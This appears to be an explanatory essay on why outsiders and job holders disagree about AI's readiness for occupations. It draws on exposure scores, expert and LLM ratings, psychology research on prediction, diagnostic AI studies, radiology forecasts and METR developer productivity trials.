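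People may expect AI to behave like a person. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on someone's behalf. Their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. That experiment concerned preferences rather than competence, and none of these studies asked about occupations. But if people do judge AI as they would a person, they have less need to guess from one performance when judging it for their own job, because they can try it on many parts of their work. That could lead them to rate AI as more ready for other people's jobs than for their own, even if nobody felt threatened by it.

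### How a list of tasks becomes an exposure score

Economists go through all of a job's listed tasks instead of relying on a single performance. Most start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Version 30.0 lists 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). Labour market analysts supplied the original information, and the department now updates it by surveying workers and occupational experts. Although workers help describe their jobs, someone else usually judges what AI can do.

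An exposure score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's listed work AI could do or speed up. To calculate one, a rater gives each task *i* a score *s*, which might be 1 if AI could help substantially and 0 if it could not. Researchers then average the scores, often giving each task a weight *w* for its importance:

exposure = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If a job has ten equally weighted tasks and AI can do nine, the job's average score is 0.9, whether the tenth task is ordering stationery or deciding that a patient is safe to go home. An average is reasonable for comparing occupations, but AI is ready for the job only if it can do all ten tasks.

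The descriptions can also be too vague to rate. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) examines the entry closest to an AI researcher's job. The first task listed is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's staff could see what was missing because they know the work, and they wrote their own list of more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear. An outsider rating nursing or surveying from a similar entry would probably not notice what was missing.

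Even a detailed list of tasks can leave out what connects them. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) points out that exposure scores capture what researchers can itemise, but not the judgement, relationships and context that often matter most in a job.

### Twenty steps in a row

A job can also be harder than its separate tasks because mistakes accumulate. Suppose it takes twenty steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an AI gets each step right 97% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the whole job right is

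0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If a job has twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the whole job correctly only about 54% of the time. Someone who watches a single step will usually see the AI succeed, and an exposure score might count all twenty steps as work AI can do. To finish the job correctly 90% of the time, the AI would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

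The obvious reply is that people make mistakes too, and get through long jobs by noticing them and trying again. An AI can do the same. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of the mistakes, and the AI then gets one more try with the same chance *p* of success. Its chance of getting a step right rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*

If the check catches 90% of mistakes, the AI gets the whole job right about 93% of the time. If it catches only 25%, the AI gets the whole job right 63% of the time. Mistakes may also cluster in a few unusual cases, and then the AI would get the whole job right more than 54% of the time even without a check.

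So the 97% figure doesn't show that an AI will fail at long jobs. The AI must be able to find its own mistakes, because one that needs a domain expert to find them is not ready for the job. This is easier in programming, where an AI agent can run its code and read the error messages, than in writing to a client, where a badly judged letter produces no error message. That probably helps explain why agents can finish such long programming tasks. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) listed recovering from failure, such as when a robot drops something, among the unsolved problems of robotics.

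### Who rated the tasks

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers, who were outsiders to nearly all of the jobs, labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not by "eyeballing" the O\*NET descriptions, as they put it. They chose the occupations they were most confident about and called one automatable only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks. An algorithm then learned from these labels, using nine O\*NET measures such as manual dexterity and negotiation, and estimated the risk for 702 occupations.

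Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks, and that occupations labelled high-risk often include work that is hard to automate. They took account of what individual workers did and estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable. A later OECD study estimated 14%.

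These lower figures rest on the same outsiders' judgements as the 47% estimate, not on those of better-informed raters. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, point out that both studies took their information about what machines could do from the same 70 labels. They also criticise Arntz and colleagues for using workers' sex, education and income, which made a taxi driver with a PhD look safer from self-driving cars than one without. So the estimates of 9%, 14% and 47% differ because of how researchers used those judgements.

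Osborne and Frey also claim a success for their algorithm. The experts had said that waiters could not be automated, the algorithm predicted that they could, and in 2016 a restaurant chain called Eatsa opened without waiters. But this shows only that some customers will do without a waiter, not that a machine could do a waiter's job.

The most widely cited exposure scores for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, with or without extra software, could at least halve the time it took without reducing quality. People familiar with OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and GPT-4 rated them separately. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 66% of 2,087 work activities. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their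 human raters came from a narrow range of occupations, which could bias their judgement of unfamiliar work. Even people who knew a great deal about AI may therefore have made the error this explanation describes.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked job holders and AI experts about the same tasks. Its database, WORKBank, covers 844 O\*NET tasks in 104 occupations. The 52 experts, all researchers and practitioners who had experience building AI agents, rated how far current AI could automate each task and how much human involvement it would need. At least two experts rated each task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.539 on automation and 0.511 on human involvement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. So people who knew AI well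 often disagreed about what it could do in other people's jobs.

The 1,500 workers had to confirm that they knew a task before rating it. Shao and colleagues asked them how much they wanted AI to do the task, rather than whether it could, reasoning that workers may have had little exposure to current AI. That concern is fair, but the AI experts may have had equally little exposure to credit analysis.

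Shao and colleagues did ask workers one question that comes close to measuring readiness, which was how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Workers generally chose more human involvement than the AI experts thought necessary. The researchers treat the answers as a preference, but the wording is about what the task requires, so the difference could also mean that workers saw difficulties the experts missed, or that they underrated AI.

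Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, compared the AI traits that 202 workers wanted with those that 197 developers would design, across 171 tasks. The workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while the developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative ones. This suggests that people who build AI can misjudge what a job needs from it. However, the comparison doesn't show that developers overrate AI, because the two groups answered different questions and nobody rated whether AI could do the tasks.

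### When a different AI does the rating

Many recent researchers ask a language model to rate the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same O\*NET tasks and the same instructions, taken from *GPTs are GPTs*. The models' estimates of the share of an average occupation's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%.

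The models agreed on 57% to 73% of the task labels. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk and another rated 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to study US counties, one model's ratings implied that AI had significantly reduced employment, while another's implied a statistically insignificant increase.

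Yin and colleagues call the method circular because it uses the technology to measure the technology's own reach. A language model is also much like an outsider, since it has never done the job and has learned about it mainly from what people have written.

Henseke and colleagues asked nine models how much AI could help with 44 kinds of task across 25 groups of British occupations. They weighted the answers by how important workers said each task was in their own job. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Ratings differed as much between versions of one company's model as between models from different companies.

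The models agreed much more closely on which jobs were more exposed than others, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their rankings. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who asked how easily developers could train AI to do each task, found correlations above 0.96 between their main model and two others. Part of that agreement probably comes from their first step, which gave a score of zero to physical tasks, about 44% of the total. Tasks such as dishwashing are easy to recognize as physical. But Yin and colleagues found that their models' rankings barely matched.

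An exposure score is therefore safer for comparing occupations than for estimating how much of any one job AI could do, and even the comparison depends on the method. Henseke and colleagues warn that they cannot detect a bias shared by all nine models, so the models could agree and still be wrong.

Mouchel (2026) argues in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* for using external evidence of what AI can do instead of a model's unsupported opinion. Records of what people ask chatbots to do are one source of evidence, but they depend on who uses each chatbot. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that records from one company's consumer customers and records from its business customers pointed to opposite effects on employment. In WORKBank, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use. Records also show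 only that someone tried AI on a task, not that a domain expert would have accepted the result.

### What the scores were meant to measure

The researchers who produce exposure scores can fairly reply that they never claimed to measure readiness. Osborne and Frey insist that their 47% "wasn't even a prediction". They estimated the share of jobs that machines could do over an unspecified number of years, not the share that machines would take over.

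This is a good answer to anyone who cited the figure as a forecast of job losses, but it only partly answers the concern about readiness. Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought machines could do every task in it, so they were judging the whole job from a written description.

The defence is stronger for *GPTs are GPTs*. It is best known for finding that 80% of US workers are in occupations where language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks. Even if a model halves the time a task takes, a person still has to do the rest. According to Ranjit and colleagues, the same paper estimated that only about 1.86% of tasks were fully automatable without human oversight. Readers who take the 80% to mean that AI can do most people's jobs are inferring something the paper did not claim.

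Many people have used the scores to answer questions they weren't designed for. Cohere notes that the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have cited the 80% figure and that it appears in US Senate proposals, three years after the paper rated an early-2023 model. AI has improved a lot since then, so the scores may now underestimate its potential, even if people still read too much into them as estimates of readiness. Yin thinks they are still useful for showing where AI is advancing fastest, provided that researchers report a range instead of a single number (*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, IZA World of Labor, 2026).

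A range would also help when researchers use such estimates to judge whether workers are wrong about their own jobs. To judge this, *Beliefs about Bots* compared tax advisers' answers with a task-based benchmark.

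## The opposing view: people in a job underrate AI

Nearly all the tax advisers gave a figure lower than the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, the people who know the work best underrate AI, and an outsider who thinks AI could do most of the work may be closer to the truth.

There are good reasons to expect people to underrate AI in their own jobs. Their income and standing depend partly on others believing their work is hard to replace. They also know the awkward parts of their own job but few of anyone else's, so their job can easily seem harder for AI to do than other jobs.

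People in a job may also have tried AI once, found it useless and never gone back. In the survey for *Beliefs about Bots*, which ran from November 2024 to April 2025, more than two-thirds of German tax firms with up to three employees said they never used generative AI, as did 39% of those with more than 11. An impression of AI can soon be out of date. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o found the right diagnosis in 49% of a set of difficult medical cases, while its o3 model, released 11 months later, found it in 79%.

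But having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. Radiologists would like to think that hospitals will always need them, but AI companies also have a motive, because they want investors to think the opposite. The opposing view needs evidence that people underrate AI in their own jobs, and much of the relevant research is older than language models.

### Unrealistic optimism

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely. They put their chance of being fired from a job about 32% below average. A whole class can't have a below-average risk, so some students seem to have underestimated theirs.

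Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) showed that people with no bias at all could produce this pattern when a misfortune is rare. Suppose one student in twenty will be fired, everyone knows who, and the answer scale stops at five times the average risk. Nineteen students correctly answer that they have no chance, which is 100% below average. The twentieth student's risk is twenty times the average, but the highest available answer is five times, or 400% above average. The average answer is then

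(19 × (−100%) + 400%) / 20 = −75%

The class looks very optimistic, even though everyone answered as accurately as the scale allowed. Few people have lost a job to AI so far, so surveys that ask people to compare their own risk with everyone else's could also make accurate answers look optimistic.

Weinstein's second experiment suggests where any real optimism comes from. Students listed the things that affected their own chances of eight events. A second group read the lists and became less optimistic, though some optimism remained. Weinstein concluded that people think of what is in their own favour and forget that others may have just as much in theirs. Nurses and accountants can each name many reasons why their own job needs a person, but they seldom hear each other's reasons.

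This result is a problem for the opposing view because, if the nurse's reasons are sound, her mistake is overrating AI in accounting, a job she doesn't know.

### Algorithm aversion

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found a different reason job holders might underrate AI. For *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), they asked people to use information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately.

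Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off each one was. Others saw only the results of their own forecasts, or no results. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on the model's. Most people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model, but most who had seen them chose their own. Even people who had seen that the model's forecasts were more accurate than theirs were less willing to rely on it. Further experiments showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

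Seeing AI make mistakes could lead people to rate it lower in their own job than in others, even if they don't feel threatened by it. A lawyer has probably seen AI make mistakes in legal work, but not in surveying. If one bad mistake is enough to put people off, lawyers will judge AI too harshly in law, and people in other jobs will do the same in their own fields.

However, the participants were not experts, and people do not always distrust algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. This roughly matches the opposing view, in which outsiders trust the machine and experts wrongly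 ignore it. *Beliefs about Bots* cites a similar finding that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists began comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a student would do well at university or a prisoner would break parole. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which a trained person weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. The formulas did better in about half the studies and about as well as the experts in nearly all the others.

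In one of these studies, Theodore Sarbin compared university counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of a formula that used only a student's rank at school and one aptitude test. The counsellors had both figures, other test results and an interview with the student, but their predictions were no more accurate than the formula's.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which many of them would have considered a major advantage.

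Experts often failed to notice how little extra information helped them. Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Between the first part and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Guessing would have given 20% accuracy.

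Comparisons between psychologists' predictions and those made by formulas are the best evidence for the opposing view, because researchers checked the predictions against what happened. They show that experience and confidence don't guarantee good judgement, even about one's own field. They also show that a machine can predict people's behaviour better than a psychologist without understanding people, since many of the formulas were little more than weighted sums.

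But prediction is a small part of a psychologist's job. Someone else had already chosen what to measure and collected the information, and the formula only combined it. Meehl also saw that a formula can leave out a fact that is obvious to a person. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but a colleague knows the professor has just broken his leg, the colleague should ignore the formula. However, experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and their corrections can make its predictions worse.

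A psychologist who insists on predicting parole violations by intuition is probably making a mistake, but may still be right that a formula could not do the rest of the job.

### German tax advisers and the official estimate

The tax adviser survey asked about whole occupations. The researchers emailed more than 80,000 addresses from Germany's official register of tax advisers and received 1,736 usable responses. About 98% of the respondents were tax advisers, and most of them ran small firms. Respondents estimated the share of core tasks in four occupations that machines could do as of 2024. The researchers compared these estimates with figures from the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

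| Occupation | Official estimate of automatable tasks | Respondents who gave a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

The researchers then showed some respondents the official figures and asked everyone to estimate again. Among those who saw all four figures, the average estimate rose by 13.1 percentage points for tax clerks but only 9.1 points for tax advisers. A statistical measure of how much the new information overrode people's old beliefs was highest for clerks and assistants, and indistinguishable from zero for tax advisers. The respondents changed their views least about their own job. They may have been protecting themselves, but they also knew that job better than the others.

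Self-protection is a poor explanation for the rest of the table. Tax advisers employ clerks, so they stand to gain from a machine that could do a clerk's work and have little reason to comfort themselves by underrating it. Respondents who saw the official figures then expected higher revenue and profits, and saw automation more as an opportunity than as a threat. Yet almost all of them had initially given a lower figure for clerks than the official one.

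The bigger problem is the official estimate itself, a kind of exposure score that gives the share of an occupation's core tasks that machines could do. The tasks come from a database that the employment agency maintains for careers advice, and experts decide whether a computer or a computer-controlled machine could do each one fully automatically. Every task counts equally, regardless of how much time it takes. Like other exposure scores, the estimate leaves out any work that isn't on the task list.

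The figure for tax clerks also makes underestimation almost inevitable. Nobody can give an answer above 100%, so anyone who thinks a clerk does even one thing a computer can't do counts as underestimating automation.

*Beliefs about Bots* defends the 100% by arguing that bookkeeping, payroll, VAT filing and record management are standardised, and that software already supported all of them before generative AI. But software that supports a task may still need a person to do it. The paper also notes that the labour market for these lower-skilled tax jobs has been tight for years, which is odd if software could do everything a clerk does. Slow adoption may partly explain this, but clerks may also do things that the database doesn't list, such as ringing a client to work out why their receipts don't add up.

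The survey shows that the advisers disagreed with the official estimate, but not who was closer to the truth. Many of the advisers had never used generative AI at work, and AI has improved a great deal since they answered. Other research found that German workers in general underestimate how much of their work machines could do, but it also used the Job-Futuromat, so it isn't an independent check.

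### MAI-DxO and the physicians

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 avoids this problem by having an AI and physicians work on the same cases. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

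The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the simulation Nori and colleagues describe in the 2025 version of the study, the physician or AI started with two or three sentences about the patient, then typed questions and ordered tests. A language model with the full case file revealed only what the physician or AI had asked for. If the file lacked a test's result, the model made up a plausible one. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one, and counted it as correct if any difference would have left treatment largely unchanged.

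MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitiser, which he admitted drinking, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

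However, the panel was not the main reason for the high scores. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right (Сизов, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, 2026), and on the emergency cases the panel added little or nothing. The result therefore depends mostly on models anyone can use, which makes it harder for a physician to dismiss as a laboratory curiosity. A separate study found a smaller advantage for AI. An OpenAI model given patients' histories made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

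The simulation includes a substantial part of a physician's work. The AI had to decide what to ask, which tests were worth the money and when it knew enough to stop. Earlier studies mostly gave the AI all the information at once. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). The simulation's cases still began with a summary, but a much shorter one.

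The simulation also leaves a lot out. Nobody had to examine a patient, because a typed question about the examination brought back the findings in clinical language. The man who had drunk hand sanitiser admitted it as soon as the panel asked, but a real patient might have denied it. No one had to treat the patients, explain the diagnosis to them or see them again when the treatment failed. The hard cases in the 2025 version included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. A family doctor sees many people who have nothing seriously wrong with them, and needs to avoid sending them for unnecessary biopsies.

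The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone on cases that they would normally refer to a specialist or discuss with colleagues. In the 2025 version, they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and could not look anything up. Physicians improved from 22% to 36% when they could use references. In the later comparison, they had references and still got less than half as many hard cases right as the AI did.

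A physician would therefore be wrong to say that AI can't work through difficult cases like these as well as a general practitioner, but could still be right that AI isn't ready to be one. The study doesn't show which of these claims physicians believe, because the reported comparison was of diagnoses, not of predictions about what AI could do.

Microsoft's next study will test MAI-DxO in conditions closer to a physician's job. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who agree to take part will talk to the system in addition to receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the physicians.

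### When experts don't know that AI did the work

The opposing view explains some results better than the idea that outsiders misunderstand other people's work. It can account for the students who rated themselves safer from AI than their classmates, and for the AI researchers who expected their own job to be automated later than most others. It also fits Shekar and colleagues' conclusion that physicians are biased against medical answers they know came from an AI.

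In Hartley and colleagues' survey, heavy users of AI feared more for their jobs than other workers did. The heavy users have presumably seen what newer tools can do, so this fits the idea that some people underrate AI in their own jobs because they are judging by old tools. It doesn't fit the idea that people underrate AI because they can't bear to admit that a machine could replace them.

The view also doesn't easily explain why experts reject AI's work when they haven't been told its source. Algorithm aversion and wounded pride can affect a judgment only if the judge knows or suspects that the work came from a machine. Professional translators who didn't know the source still ranked human translations above machine translations. The trained writers who had rejected AI's prose blind came to prefer it once the AI had been trained on an author's books.

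Experts can sometimes guess that a text came from AI, so the writers may have marked the passages down because they recognised the clichés as a sign of it. This is less of a concern with Freitag and colleagues' translators, who had to mark each error in the text. Another translator can check whether a marked sentence is wrong, whatever the first suspected about its source.

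## Where the views part, and whose forecasts came true

People who think outsiders overrate AI and people who think job holders underrate it can accept the same survey results but disagree about what causes the own-other gap.

One dispute is whether people's ratings of AI's readiness for a job depend on what they know about the job or what they stand to lose to AI. Most people who know a job well also earn their living from it, but some have only the knowledge or only the financial stake. A retired translator knows the work but no longer has a wage to protect, while a working translator's husband may depend on her income without ever having translated a page. The retired translator should rate AI much as working translators do if knowledge drives the ratings, and the husband should if money does. Pride complicates this comparison, because people stay proud of their work after they retire,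 and that could also affect their ratings.

Another way to separate the two is to see whether job holders' low marks for AI survive blind grading.

People also disagree because one is thinking of particular tasks and the other of the whole job. An engineer who cites MAI-DxO's diagnoses and a physician who points to the rest of the work on a ward can both be right.

How much the outsiders' mistake matters also depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose they miss a third of what a job involves. If AI learns to do that third within a year, the mistake hardly matters, and a company that listened to the job holders will have planned badly. If it takes thirty years, the outsiders will have been wrong for most of a career.

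Forecasts help with this because people can go back and check them. Three of them concern radiologists, AI researchers and programmers.

### Radiology ten years on

Both of the deadlines that Geoffrey Hinton gave radiology in 2016 have now passed, the five years in 2021 and the ten this year.

US hospitals have kept training radiologists. Inside Story reports a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) gives 1,241 for 2026. Hospitals filled 97.6% of the 2026 posts, down from 98.4% in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all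 occupations.

It would have been a mistake to stop training radiologists in 2016. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. If many others did the same, the predictions helped cause the shortage that is now evidence against them.

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women is better evidence of how well AI reads scans than jobs and pay are. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest ones.

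The radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

Hinton could fairly cite this trial, in which software did the second radiologist's work for most of the women and did it well. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI would do better alone. Screening also suits machine learning unusually well, because technicians take the same few pictures of every woman to answer one question, and hospitals later find out who had cancer.

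The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton made the prediction, writes that AI has done well in radiology where developers have put in the effort and the data are clean, but that such cases are a minority. For many other questions, there aren't enough reliably classified images to learn from. Someone also has to choose the right model and know what to ask it.

In 2026 the debate is mostly about how to combine radiologists and AI. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a person wouldn't. Radiologists therefore have to check its decisions, nearly all of which will be right, to find the few that are wrong. Another radiologist, Paul Yi, told Smithsonian Magazine that this takes "a whole mental rewiring".

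Hinton was an outsider who overestimated AI's readiness for the job, which fits the claim. The radiologists who disagreed with him had an obvious interest in doing so, but they were right. This is only one forecast, though, and it became famous because it failed. If an outsider had correctly predicted in 2016 that AI would soon draft routine letters, no one would have written articles about the prediction ten years later.

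### AI researchers on AI research

In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when it would become feasible to automate each of four occupations, and when it would become feasible to automate all occupations. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest answer among researchers who had studied in Europe, North America and Asia.

| Occupation | Years until automation, counted from 2016 |
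|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10–13 |
| Retail salesperson | 10–20 |
| Surgeon | 31–46 |
| AI researcher | 80–124 |
| All occupations | 104–169 |

The exact figures deserve little weight. Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations, and those who had studied in Asia predicted that AI researchers' work would be automated in 109 years but all occupations in 104, which is impossible because AI research is one of those occupations. The order is clear, though, since researchers in every region expected their own job to outlast a surgeon's by decades.

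AI researchers still thought this way in 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, 91 researchers named one in computing or mathematics, more than in any other field. Healthcare practitioners and technicians got 56 answers, and managers got 49. One version of the question about AI researchers was the most skipped question in the survey.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The researchers of 2016 had given much later dates, between 2096 and 2140.

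The 2027 date is still a forecast, so nobody can yet say that AI researchers were wrong about their own job, although it now looks likely that they were.

The group's main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

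The forecasters' own record includes both overestimates and underestimates of AI progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

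Other people who follow AI closely have predicted test scores well. Epoch AI checked forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had worked on AI or studied it. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a set of machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a score set by human experts, their median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. But Epoch AI warns that those problems are much cleaner than real research, with quick feedback and few things going on at once, so a high score doesn't mean AI can do a researcher's job.

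AI does seem to be quickly getting more useful for such work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. This was a pilot with one task, and a person worked with the AI throughout.

If the 2027 forecast comes true, it will be the best evidence for the opposing view. People who knew both the job and AI would have underrated AI, and their dates would have been roughly 70 to 110 years too late.

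It still wouldn't prove that they were protecting themselves. In 2016 the same researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in under six years, but it still couldn't in 2023. They also thought AI was 43 years from routinely proving theorems fit for top journals. Ten years after that forecast, as Williams reported, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't meet the journal milestone, which requires AI to work alone and choose its own theorems, but 43 years now looks far too long.

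So the researchers overrated AI at a shop assistant's work and underrated it at a mathematician's, though they were outsiders to both. This fits Moravec's paradox better than either side's account of insiders and outsiders. AI research is largely mathematics and programming, and the researchers may have underrated AI at that kind of work whether it was their own job or someone else's.

### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

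Forecasts about programming were tested much sooner. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. METR also asked economists and AI experts to predict the result.

| Who | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
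|---|---|
| Economists, predicting | 39% less |
| AI experts, predicting | 38% less |
| Developers, predicting | 24% less |
| Developers, looking back | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists' forecasts were off by 58 percentage points and the developers' by 43, which fits the claim that outsiders make the larger error. But the developers knew the work, and their error was only about a quarter smaller. Even after months of doing tasks with and without AI, they still thought it had saved them time, when it had slowed them down.

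The developers overstated how much AI helped them, even though they knew the job. This counts against a simple outsider account, in which people misjudge AI because they don't know the work. It counts equally against the opposing view, because these developers had a reason to understate AI's usefulness. Perhaps work feels quicker when a machine does the typing, even if checking the result takes longer.

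The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. It used AI tools from early 2025, and it measured how much they helped a person, not whether AI could do the job unaided.

METR (2026) has since tried to repeat the trial, starting in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

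METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. It believes AI speeds developers up more now than in early 2025, but regards the trial as only very weak evidence of how much.

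Developers may still be better at judging which tasks suit AI than at judging how much it helps overall. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed data from the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks.

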